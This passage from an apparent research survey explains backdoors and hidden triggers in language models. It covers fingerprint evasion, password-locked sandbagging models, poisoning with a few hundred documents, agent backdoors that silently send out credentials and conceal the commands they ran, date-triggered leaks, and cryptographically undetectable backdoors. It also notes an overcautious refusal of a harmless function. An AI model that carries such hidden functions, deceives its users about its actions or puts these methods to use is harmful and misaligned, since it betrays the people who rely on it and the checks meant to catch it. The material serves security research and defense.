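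An easier option for a thief who knows about fingerprints is to have the software skip the most probable tokens at the start of each answer. Nasery and colleagues tested ten published designs against a hostile host that had the stolen weights and knew how the fingerprinting method worked, but did not know the secret queries. Most designs teach the model to recite one exact answer, which makes that answer by far the most probable continuation. If the fingerprint is the question "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "Paris", the service skips "Paris" and gives a slightly different answer.

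Skipping likely tokens in every answer would make the service worse for customers, but the host can limit the damage by skipping them only where the model gives one token a suspiciously high probability. Designs with strange-looking queries are also vulnerable because the host can refuse to answer text that no normal user would write.

The table compares results from the two kinds of test for four designs. The last column gives the share of fingerprint queries that the hostile host answered without revealing the mark.

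| Design | Fingerprints left after fine-tuning | Queries evaded by a hostile host |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Close to none, at large scale | 100% |
| Chain&Hash | Close to none, at large scale | 100% |
| Sensible but uncommon answers | 77% of 1,024; over 60% of 8,192 | 100% |
| *FPEdit* | 98–100% | 100% |

Eight of the ten designs failed completely, including the one that used sensible but uncommon answers, which some of the same researchers had proposed earlier that year. Of the other two, one failed on 94% of queries and the other on 65%. Durability under fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how well a fingerprint holds up against a thief who is trying to hide the theft. Fingerprints are still useful for catching careless or uninformed copying, which is perhaps more common.

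### Recovering and forging a fingerprint

The owner also has to worry about others finding the hidden text. Instructional Fingerprinting relied on there being too many possible queries for anyone to guess the right one. Hoscilowicz and colleagues searched for the answer instead of the query. They took a Llama 2 model with a planted fingerprint, bypassed the prompt template, and gave the model a single token as its entire input. They let it continue with whatever was most probable, and repeated this for every token in its vocabulary. Forcing a model to learn a text tends to give that text an abnormally high probability. One token made the model repeat the fingerprint, the Japanese word for "hedgehog", over and over.

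The search took an hour and a half on one graphics processor. Hoscilowicz and colleagues applied it to six fingerprinted models, and it revealed the hidden text in all six. Only two of the models repeated the text endlessly. It was less conspicuous in the other four, where an attacker might have had to pick it out from other high-probability text, such as common fragments of program code. The method requires the weights, or at least control over the exact input. The hidden text did not appear in an ordinary chat window.

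The researchers failed to recover the trigger, even after trying many variations. They suspect that training makes the hidden answer more probable but hardly affects the probability of the trigger. However, a thief who has found the answer can remove it with a little more fine-tuning, without knowing the trigger. The researchers also showed how to hide text better, by adding a training penalty that makes the text improbable unless the trigger comes first. At the time they knew of no attack that could extract text hidden this way. The same method would also protect secret messages that someone smuggles inside a model.

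Evidence of ownership can also be forged. According to *iSeal* (2025), some identification methods rely on a model's natural features instead of planting anything, so anyone who can query the model could extract similar features and claim to own it. *SELF* (2025) demonstrated a forgery against a related method that computes the fingerprint from the weights and an input. It found an input that made an unrelated model, Qwen1.5-7B, look like a relative of Llama2-7B, whose owner could then have accused an innocent developer.

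Planted pairs resist this better, as long as the owner can prove they chose the pairs in advance. Otherwise a dishonest owner could query a rival's model first, write down an odd answer and present it as a fingerprint. *iSeal* proposes keeping part of the secret outside the model, so a thief who has all the weights still cannot get it.

If a fingerprint leaks, customers suffer little, because it only triggers a strange answer, and the owner loses one piece of evidence. The loss is much greater if a password that unlocks a skill leaks.

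### Models that need a password

Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), built password-locked models for safety testers to practice on. When a model answers poorly, a tester needs to know whether it lacks the skill or is not showing it. If researchers have hidden the skill on purpose, they can check whether the tester finds it.

They trained a model to imitate a weak model on problems without a password and a strong model on problems with one. Their usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. To stop the model from reacting to just any odd sentence, they put a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", in 80% of the examples with weak answers.

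Further training on a few demonstrations recovered the hidden skill without the password, as El Feghali, Patel and colleagues point out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026). The skill is still in the weights, and the password only affects whether the model uses it.

Two papers from August 2026 unlock such models without changing their weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) installed four kinds of lock in three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. It recovered the hidden skill by altering the models' internal numbers while they ran, much like the steering that Anthropic named as a possible method for Fable 5. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) did something similar with eleven password-locked models, using about 40 pairs of recordings of each model's internal numbers with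 and without the lock active. The method worked as well as fine-tuning, but became unreliable when the lock also included training that scrambles the internal numbers.

These newer results are weaker evidence than they seem that an outsider could unlock a model. For the password-locked models, the unlocked recordings came from runs with the correct password. The method shows that a lock is a small, reversible change inside the model, but someone without the password would need another source of good answers for comparison. Fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids this limitation because the good answers can come from a textbook or another model.

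Some researchers want to use such locks in products. Liu, Wang and colleagues' *SudoLM* (2024) makes a model refuse medical questions unless the system prompt contains a secret key, which the researchers describe as a backdoor trigger. The key is 10 random tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so there are more than 10^40 possible keys. They trained the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred reply to a medical question was a detailed answer when the key was present and a refusal when it was not. The training material came from about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum, a fifth of which they kept back for testing.

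Li and colleagues tested a similar medical lock as one of their four functions. With the trigger, it opened every time on three of the four models and 82% of the time on Gemma-2. It never opened without the trigger. When they put all four functions into Gemma-2 together, the lock became much less reliable, apparently because the others overrode it. A lock that sometimes fails to open would inconvenience doctors, and interference between planted functions would make it hard to maintain.

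### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues argue that a password in the prompt is inherently weak because it is ordinary input. In their Tiered Language Models, the key is a list of swaps that the user's software makes between parts of the model in different layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. The public uses the model M(θ), where θ stands for the published weights, and key holders use M(C_K(θ)), where C_K rearranges those weights without changing their values.

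Rearranging a finished model would destroy it, so the developer has to plan for the key from the start. In the first stage, the developer trains the movable 5% of the weights only in the rearranged version and the rest in both versions, so the public version comes to rely mostly on the weights that stay in place. In the second stage, the developer trains only the movable weights, using private data in the rearranged version, and penalizes changes in the public version's answers. The first stage can add as little as about 5% to the computation needed for training.

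The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million weights. After private training, the keyed version of the larger model won more than 85% of comparisons on an instruction-following test, against about 15% for the public version. The smaller model learned 400 invented facts about people and recalled all of them with the key but none without it. The researchers say the scheme withstands attempts to extract the private skills by fine-tuning, and still works if part of the key leaks. However, the models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers used harmless skills in place of dangerous ones.

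A leak of the complete key would be worse here than for a hosted chatbot, whose operator can block the leaked password and train in a new one. Published weights are already on other people's computers, so anyone with the key and a copy of the model permanently keeps access to the private skills. The developer cannot change the key in those copies, and a new key requires another round of pretraining.

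None of these locks can verify who is using the key, so someone who found it in a doctor's email would get the same access as the doctor. A company could issue several keys, but it would still need ordinary records of who holds them.

### Conditions that nobody planted

Companies train chatbots on many separate collections of examples, each meant to teach one behavior, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn accidental features of these collections. If the prompts in a coding collection happen to use formal language, the model may learn to write code in response to formal language.

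The researchers found examples in models that were current in early 2026. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a harmless function called purchaseVoucher, apparently because the words sounded financial. GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for sunny, rainy and snowy days into a program. They wrote 20 rewordings of each prompt that had caused such a fault and asked for 100 answers to each version. In most of their experiments, tens of percent of the answers still had the fault.

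A program wrote 360 prompts per round from a list of features, such as "the query is in Russian", and a second model scored the answers for a chosen fault. The next round favored the features that had produced the worst answers. When the program searched for unjustified refusals, it found them in all 75 of its final results for GPT-5.1, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show how easily the search found the fault, not how often users would encounter it.

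Harmful behavior can also acquire accidental triggers. Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes harmful behavior elsewhere, as CrowdStrike suspected had happened in DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions. But when a user said "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful, while the same sentence about a road trip produced none.

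Another experiment trained models on a mix of deliberately insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, harmful answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With only 20% insecure code, a system prompt that asked for the answer as a piece of Python text raised the rates to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. After training on 10,000 further examples of good behavior, meant to repair the model, GPT-4o still gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time when the Python prompt was present, about ten times as often as without it.

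Developers sometimes try to prevent such spillover by adding a line to the training prompts that asks for the odd behavior, so that the model treats it as a response to a request. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with the 90 facts about Hitler, using the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without it, most of the trained models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, even when the user asked for the unusual format. When the experimenters put the line back, it acted as a trigger, and the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

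Accidental conditions tend to fire on anything that resembles the training data, and often only some of the time, whereas a carefully planted trigger fires almost every time and doesn't fire on near misses. DeepSeek-R1's occasional insecure code near the word "Tibet" therefore looks more like the accidental fish recipes than the planted "Quartz ledger:" trigger. This is only a rough guide, since the roleplaying line worked nearly every time although nobody wanted it to.

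Murray and colleagues also studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published all its training data. They traced many of its faults to particular patterns in that data, then changed the data to check that those patterns were the cause. The commercial models' training data is secret, so for those models they could only show that the reactions existed.

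## Experiments in which a hidden function leaks data or disables the model

A fingerprint or a password does little harm when triggered, but researchers have used much the same training to plant functions that leak a customer's private data or make a model useless. The danger depends partly on who could plant such a function and what they would still have to do once the customer has the model.

### A query that returns a customer's training data

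Companies often fine-tune an open model on their own examples and offer the result to the public, perhaps as a support chatbot. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the model's publisher can steal those examples. Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it to respond to a secret instruction. After a company has fine-tuned the model and put it online, the publisher types the instruction like any other user, and the model replies with text from the company's training set.

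The customer's set pairs queries with good answers, and the attack recovers only the queries. Zhang and colleagues consider the queries more sensitive than the answers. A thief can easily get answers to stolen queries from another strong model, but can hardly guess the queries themselves.

The researchers planted the function in two ways, using 5,000 general examples in place of the publisher's own data. The first method was ordinary fine-tuning. The input was the secret instruction plus an opening word, such as "What", and the desired output was a real query from the publisher's data that began with that word. In another 400 examples, none of the queries began with the given word, and the desired output was an apology. The researchers mixed these with the ordinary examples to preserve the model's general abilities.

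The second method added reinforcement learning. The model produced attempts, and the training software rewarded each one according to how much of a real query it reproduced. If r is the attempt, x the real query that agrees with it longest, and p the beginning that the two share, the reward was

2|p| / (|x| + |r|),

where the bars mean length in tokens. An attempt of 20 tokens that follows a 20-token query for the first ten and then goes astray scores 0.5. The researchers also used this score, which they call the match ratio, to measure how well the theft worked.

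### Why the model repeats its training queries

Imagine a firm that sells accounting software. It fine-tunes an open model on 5,000 old support tickets and the replies its staff sent. One ticket reads "Why did you charge Hillcrest Dental twice in March?" For each pair, the training software adds up two errors:

L = error(ticket) + error(reply, given the ticket).

The firm needs only the second term, because its chatbot will never have to write a ticket. But several common training programs, including Hugging Face's TRL, include the first term by default. That term trains the model to predict each ticket word by word, and after several passes through the data the model can reproduce many tickets exactly.

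Visitors to the chatbot would normally never see these tickets. A chat program marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The model has learned to produce tickets in the user's part, but visitors only get text from the assistant's part. The secret instruction makes the model write in its reply what it would otherwise predict for the user.

Zhang and colleagues measured this connection for queries that begin with "Please". They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the next word under the secret instruction with those it assigned in the user's part. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.61 without the hidden function and 0.11 with it.

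The publisher can plant the function without knowing anything about the firm. The function makes the model repeat users' messages from its training data, and the firm supplies those messages when it fine-tunes the model.

### How much the researchers recovered

The experiments used four open models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion. The researchers lacked the computing power to try reinforcement learning on the largest. The "customer" fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a general collection of instructions, or on 5,000 from a finance collection. Fewer than 1% of these queries were also in the publisher's data, so the models must have learned nearly all of them from the customer's data.

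In the realistic setting, the publisher does not know how the customer's queries begin. This is a small obstacle, because most queries start with one of a small set of words. The 50 most common opening words covered 88.5% of the Dolly examples and 96.4% of the finance ones. The researchers took a public list of opening words, dropped those that seemed absent from the customer's data, and collected 2,000 replies for each of the rest. In the best case they recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word.

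In the ideal setting, where the attackers knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, they recovered 94.9% of the queries from the largest model. Larger models generally leaked more.

Models can leak data even without a hidden function. In one comparison on the Dolly dataset, Qwen2.5-7B leaked 9.1% of the queries without tampering and 39.6% after a hidden function was planted with the first method. Its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, was 71.3% in both cases, so a customer choosing models by that benchmark would not have noticed the difference.

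After the release, the publisher must find products built on its model, which is easy when customers name the model they started from. When they don't, a fingerprint helps. The researchers trained two models to give a nonsense answer to a nonsense query, and versions fine-tuned from them still gave that answer 99% and 81% of the time. The publisher must also be able to query the product, which excludes models that only a firm's own staff can use.

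The attack also needs many replies. Collecting 2,000 replies for each of 50 opening words takes 100,000 replies, and the ideal setting, with 200 replies for every query in the set, took about a million. An operator who reads its logs might notice the same odd instruction repeated so often, though a patient attacker could spread the requests over many accounts.

The experiment is otherwise close to ordinary practice, because it used popular models, standard software and default settings. The researchers acted as both publisher and customer, so their results show that the theft is feasible but are not evidence that any publisher has tried it.

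### Which defenses worked

A suspicious customer could ask the model, in their own words, to repeat its training queries. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a reworded request recovered 26.7% of the queries from a model with the hidden function and 4.6% from a clean model, a difference that would be a reasonable warning sign. But a publisher can make the function harder to detect by using a nonsense phrase as the secret instruction. The phrase then recovered 35.9% of the queries, while a plainly worded request recovered only 6.2%.

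The table shows how other measures changed the average match between the model's replies and real queries. The figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, except those for differential privacy, which come from tests on Llama 3.1 8B with math problems. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence.

| Measure | Average match without it | Average match with it |
|---|---|---|
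| Fine-tuning only a small add-on to the weights | 29.8% | 30.6% |
| Storing the finished model at lower precision | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| Adding 1,000 examples of safe refusals | 29.8% | 33.9% |
| Differential privacy | 50.9% | 0.9–1.3% |
| Leaving the queries out of the training error | 29.8% | 5.2% |

Training on the customer's data for more passes made the theft easier because the model memorized the queries better. Differential privacy nearly stopped the theft but cut the model's accuracy on a math test from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%.

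Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defense they examined was satisfactory, but a result in their appendix suggests a possible one. Leaving out the queries removes the first term of the error, so training no longer rewards memorizing tickets, and the match falls below the 13.4% that a clean model reached with the default setting. They present this as a condition that the attack depends on, but a customer who controls the training software can use it as a defense if they know that the setting matters. A firm that rents a fine-tuning service may not get to choose.

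### Earlier "privacy backdoors"

The idea of stealing fine-tuning data through a tampered model was about a year old by then. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, edited the weights of existing models directly to build what they called data traps. A trap is a small unit inside the network that computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

from its input x, using the weights w and b. The attacker sets w and b so that only a rare input makes h positive. When a training example does so, the training step changes w by an amount proportional to x times some factor, and changes b in proportion to the same factor. Someone who later reads the weights can divide the first change by the second and get x, which is the private example. The same step has to push the unit so far down that it never fires again, because later examples would otherwise overwrite the first.

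Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from an image model and from BERT, an older text model. One was the question "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?"

Here too, the publisher plants the hidden function, but it needs much more access afterwards. In most of the experiments, it had to read the weights of the fine-tuned model, which a company that sells access to a chatbot would not hand over. With queries alone, the researchers could reconstruct training examples only from a simple image network. The traps also made the models somewhat less accurate, and the researchers assumed that the customer was training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The theft that Zhang and colleagues demonstrated does not require the weights or a classifier.

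Feng and Tramèr also tested differential privacy, whose strength depends on how much noise the customer adds. Many people add little noise because they expect real attacks to leak far less than the theoretical worst case. When the starting model had been tampered with, the leak came close to that worst case.

*Privacy Backdoors* (2024), published the same month, describes a less ambitious attack. Its tampered models let an attacker tell with much higher precision whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data were hospital records, that alone could reveal that someone had been a patient. The paper recommends that model makers publish checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. These would expose an altered copy of a well-known model, but would not help if the original publisher were dishonest.

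### A leak that starts only when the model has tools

A chatbot can leak data only in text that somebody reads, but an agent, which is a model connected to tools that open files or run programs, can send the data out itself. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) of the security company JFrog planted the second kind of leak in the open model Qwen3-8B. The training took about three hours on one Apple computer and produced a small add-on to the model's weights.

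The hidden function activates when the model's input shows that a tool for running commands is available. The model then opens the conversation with one command, which reads a secret from the computer's settings, where programs often keep passwords for other services, and sends it to the attacker. It then answers the user's question as usual. All the secrets in the experiment were fake.

The training set had 1,944 conversations, and the researchers actually ran every command in them inside an isolated environment. Some examples had no tool or began in the middle of a conversation, and the model was supposed to do nothing unusual in these cases. These examples worked like the near misses that make other triggers precise.

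The researchers then tested five formats for calling tools under nine conditions each, and the model behaved as designed in all 45 cases. The secret could get out in only 25 of them, and in those the model issued the command. In another 15, something the leak needed was missing, such as the secret or the network connection, and the command failed quietly. In the remaining five, the model had no tool and just answered the question. The unaltered Qwen3-8B never tried to send anything in 24 tests.

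A chat test misses the hidden function because its trigger is the setting in which the model runs, and no prompt in a plain chat window can meet that condition. When the model has a command tool, nearly every conversation meets it, and a single conversation on a monitored machine could be enough to expose the leak. Customers can therefore test for the function easily, if they think to do so. Haryati and Zychlinski made a similar mistake when an early version of their quality check passed a model whose hidden function fired only with certain system prompts, because they had tested only system prompts of that kind.

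Users would have little chance of noticing. The visible replies never mentioned the command, and the model did not disclose it in any of the ten trials in which the researchers asked directly what it had run. The model also ran commands on its own in all 20 trials in which the system prompt prohibited this. On a short set of chat and programming tasks, it solved all 12, while the original model solved 11.

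Anyone who can publish a model or an add-on could plant this function, and afterwards they need only a server to receive the data. They don't have to find the customer, type a trigger or wait for a particular topic, so this leak is easier to exploit than the theft of training queries. It is also less selective, because it would run on a security researcher's computer as readily as on a victim's.

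The experiment covered one fairly small model, one named secret, one agent program and six opening messages. Companies usually run agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit damage. The secret still leaked in five of six tool formats when the sandbox's firewall blocked almost all outgoing traffic. When the researchers also restricted traffic to approved destinations, nothing got out, and the log recorded the refused attempts. Customers can prevent this leak by keeping passwords out of the agent's environment or by not giving it a command tool.

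In other agents, something the user says triggers the hidden leak. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the trigger is the meaning of a message, and the payload sends out what the assistant has stored about the user. In the paper's example, a VTuber (an online performer who appears as an animated character) has told an assistant personal details over many sessions. An attacker could combine the leaked details with social engineering to identify the performer. Haryati and Zychlinski also describe a demonstration in which the company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 training a model to steal a software project's passwords when a trigger phrase appears.

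### Gibberish after 250 documents

A function that disables a model is simpler than one that leaks data, because no data has to travel back to the planter. The planter may not even need to publish a model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and other researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small number of documents in the training data was enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

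They trained 72 models in all, and then gave each one 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. To measure gibberish they used perplexity,

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i),

where p_i is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, and without the trigger the models wrote normally. A hundred documents were not enough.

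The required number of documents hardly depended on the size of the model or of its training data. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which was about 260 billion tokens. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the 2024 study that first tested this attack, had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would be roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

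A likely reason is that text without the trigger does nothing to correct the model's response to it, which also helps triggers survive safety training. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Whether this worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

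This is the only one of these functions that a complete outsider could plant in a large company's model. The outsider has to get text onto web pages that the company will collect. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. The outsider then has to get the trigger into something the model reads, as site owners did with Anthropic's test string.

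But the models in the experiment were small by current standards, and the researchers did not give them the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They say they did not assess whether the function would survive it. In a related test, they taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, found that ordinary fine-tuning effectively disabled the functions they had planted in a 1.8-billion-weight version of Google's Gemini Nano. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiments, planted behavior could survive safety training, but the researchers had planted it after the first stage of training. It is still unknown whether functions planted through web pages would survive such training.

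In its own account of the study, Anthropic argues that getting any chosen page into the training data, and then designing a function that survives later training, is harder for an attacker than reaching the required number of poisoned pages. Someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page gets in could simply make it longer. This argument is reasonable, although the company has an interest in how people judge the risk. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complicated behavior.

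### Output that does not end, and refusals

A model can also become unavailable by failing to end its answers. A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token, and without it, the model continues until it reaches a limit set by the operator. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, trained models to keep generating in this way and distinguished between two kinds of people who might plant the behavior.

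A data contributor can only supply training examples. Through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the researchers trained GPT-4o on nine ordinary examples and one whose answer repeated itself up to the maximum length, which cost less than a dollar. When later asked to repeat something a number of times, the model produced 16,384 tokens, the maximum, compared with about 500 after training on ordinary examples only. The quality of its other answers did not drop. The change affected only this fine-tuned copy, so it would harm users of products built on that copy but not other users of GPT-4o.

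A publisher also controls the training method. In this setting, Gao and colleagues used the phrase "in 2025 year" as the trigger and added a term to the training error that penalized the end token at every position. They tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion weights. With the trigger, two of them always ran to 16,384 tokens, and the other two averaged more than 13,000. Without the trigger, their answers were about as long as before. For the smallest Llama model, one triggered request produced about 120 times as much text as a normal one, which occupies the operator's hardware and raises the bill.

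They also planted the phrase in agents. In every test, the programming agents wrote a program that never ends. Agents that operate a computer got stuck 90% to 100% of the time. Shopping agents got stuck 97% to 100% of the time, repeatedly clicking on a product whose purchase button did not work. The shopping test also needed a prepared product in the shop, so whoever planted the phrase would have to control something on the seller's side.

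After release, whoever planted the function must get the phrase into a request to trigger it, though the phrase is ordinary enough that it could also appear by accident. The harm is easier to contain than a leak. If an operator limits answers to 1,000 tokens and stops programs after a few minutes, each triggered request would do little harm, although a large number of them could still slow the service down.

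Making a model refuse requests is the least noticeable way to disable it. In the closest experiments, the "safety mode" and the medical lock described earlier, the models refuse only certain requests. Training a model to refuse every request would probably be easier, because it would learn a single fixed reply, like the fixed answers used as fingerprints. Users might also mistake the refusals for an overcautious safety filter, which would make the hidden function harder to recognize than one that produces gibberish.

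### Functions that wait for a date or for enough use

Someone who plants a hidden function can keep it hidden during the customer's tests by making it wait until a later date. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to leak passwords once the date in the system message fell in 2026. They had a language model generate about 9,000 programming conversations and made two copies of each, one with an earlier year and one with the year 2026 and an added command that uploads the passwords.

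The function fired on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the others. The replies never mentioned it. Each 2026 copy kept the reply from the harmless conversation, so the models learned to report only the legitimate work. The researchers had not trained them to lie about the upload. When shown the same command and its result, the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. More than 95% of the time, the trained models issued the harmful command alongside the one the user wanted, which makes it easy to overlook in a list.

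Pallakonda and colleagues made 161 training runs with the smaller model to find out how many poisoned examples this takes. As in the 250-document study, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. But the model never learned the hidden function from fewer than 750 examples, and commonly learned it only from about 1,000. The two studies used different kinds of training, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they fit Anthropic's caution that complicated behavior may need more poisoned examples.

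The examples also must not outnumber the clean ones. When they did, in most of the models that had learned the function, it also fired without the date, which would reveal it. Near the threshold, the result depended on the model's random starting point. Four runs that differed only in this way finished with almost the same training error, but the function fired in 23% of triggered requests in one and 99.7% in another.

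In this case, the model's publisher plants the function and afterwards needs only a place to receive the passwords. The function activates when the chosen date arrives, provided that the customer's own software tells the model the date. Customers can test for this by running the model on an isolated machine with the date set several years ahead. The test should expose a function triggered by a particular year, as long as it covers that year and gives the model its usual tools.

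Pallakonda and colleagues mention work from 2024 in which Price and others used news headlines from after the end of a model's training data as the trigger. Testing such a model only on older texts will never set it off. This trigger is also harder to simulate than a date, because testers can't know future headlines in advance.

A hidden function can also wait by keeping a count. A model normally retains nothing between separate conversations, but in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) had models leave invisible characters in their answers. If a user later pastes such an answer into a new conversation, for example to have the model revise a piece of code, the model can read these marks and add to them. In the simplest version, it adds one mark each time, so the number of marks shows how often it has worked on the text.

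Their main demonstration, which they call a time bomb, used eight marks. Each one stood for a sign that the user's business was in trouble, such as unpaid wages or a lost lawsuit. If s is the list of marks in the text that the model receives and d the list of signs it finds in the new request, the model writes back

s′ = s OR d,

which means that a mark stays set once any conversation has set it. When all eight were set, the model recommended an invented cryptocurrency. No single request has to contain all the signs, so a tester who tries prompts one at a time would probably never see the payload.

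Salem and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The models recommended the currency 90.1% to 98.4% of the time when all the marks were set, and less than 2% of the time otherwise. The models were less accurate at the intermediate steps. They identified all the signs in a request correctly in about 80% of cases, so some time bombs would go off early or late. The tests simulated earlier conversations by inserting random sets of marks, which is an easier condition than weeks of real editing.

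A model's publisher can plant a time bomb in the weights, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model can plant one by describing the scheme in the system prompt. When Salem and colleagues tried the system prompt, models that reason before they answer followed it much more reliably than those that don't. Whoever plants the time bomb needs nothing afterwards, but it depends on users continuing to feed the model its own text. In these experiments, it only made the model give a bad recommendation. A counter could presumably trigger a refusal or a leak in the same way, but the researchers did not test either.

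Software that deletes invisible characters would break this version of the scheme. According to the paper, a model could instead hide its marks in word choice or punctuation, which would be harder for a filter to remove but also harder for the model to do reliably.

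## Mathematical results on hidden functions that testing cannot find

Customers could have exposed most of the functions in these experiments by testing under the right conditions, for example with a later date or a command tool. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some hidden functions would go undetected by every practical test. Their proofs use cryptography and apply to classifiers rather than chatbots.

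The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But Snoogle has built the model so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, gets the application approved. Snoogle sells this service to applicants.

The planter in such a scheme needs two procedures. One produces the model h̃ and a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

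h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the answers are +1 and −1. The function is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained model noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, so the planter can respond to faster computers with a longer key.

### A signature check inside the model

A digital signature scheme has a secret key, which lets its holder sign any message, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not produce one.

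To plant the function, Snoogle trains an ordinary model h, generates a pair of keys and adds a checker that contains the public key. The checker treats each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a space σ where a signature could go. The combined model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get an application approved, Snoogle sets y to the answer it wants, signs w and y with the secret key, and writes the signature into the space σ. A signature of n bits changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. Those changes are easy to hide in the pixels of a photograph but would be hard to hide in a short form.

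The models h̃ and h can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find a difference. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient strategy will find even one input on which the two disagree, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also assumes they exist.

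A tester who has the weights still cannot trigger the function, but may well notice the checker, which the planter does not try to hide in this version. A bank could therefore find the checker only if it ran the model itself rather than renting access.

The function is also "non-replicable", meaning that people who have seen triggered inputs cannot make new ones. Each of Snoogle's signatures fits only one application, unlike Anthropic's test string, which anyone who saw it could paste into any page.

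Further training usually leaves the checker intact, as it does many planted triggers, because the checker has no effect on inputs without a valid signature. The paper also shows how to protect a whole network by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight then never changes the output, so training has no effect. A customer would probably notice this when trying to fine-tune the model.

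### How far random testing gets

If a share p of prompts sets off a trigger, a tester needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of finding it, by the earlier formula for the chance of missing a trigger. The table applies this estimate to four triggers, on the assumption that the two topics appear independently, each in 1% of prompts, and that the random words come from a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Trigger | Share of test prompts that meet it | Prompts for a 95% chance |
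|---|---|---|
| A common topic | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Two such topics together | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Three random words in a fixed order | 1 in 10^14 | About 4 × 10^14 |
| 256 random bits | 1 in 10^77 | About 3 × 10^77 |

A few hundred varied prompts will probably set off a hidden function that is triggered by a common topic. But if the trigger is a string of 256 random bits, a tester who sent a billion prompts a second for ten years would have about a 3 in 10^60 chance of finding it.

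These figures apply only to blind guessing. A model that learned a random trigger through ordinary training might react slightly to near misses, and a tester could use those reactions to get closer to the trigger. Hoscilowicz and colleagues recovered hidden replies from a model's weights without knowing the trigger, and practical scanners look for similar side effects. The signature construction is stronger than a long random trigger because its proof covers every efficient method that relies on queries, not just guessing.

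### Hiding the function in random numbers

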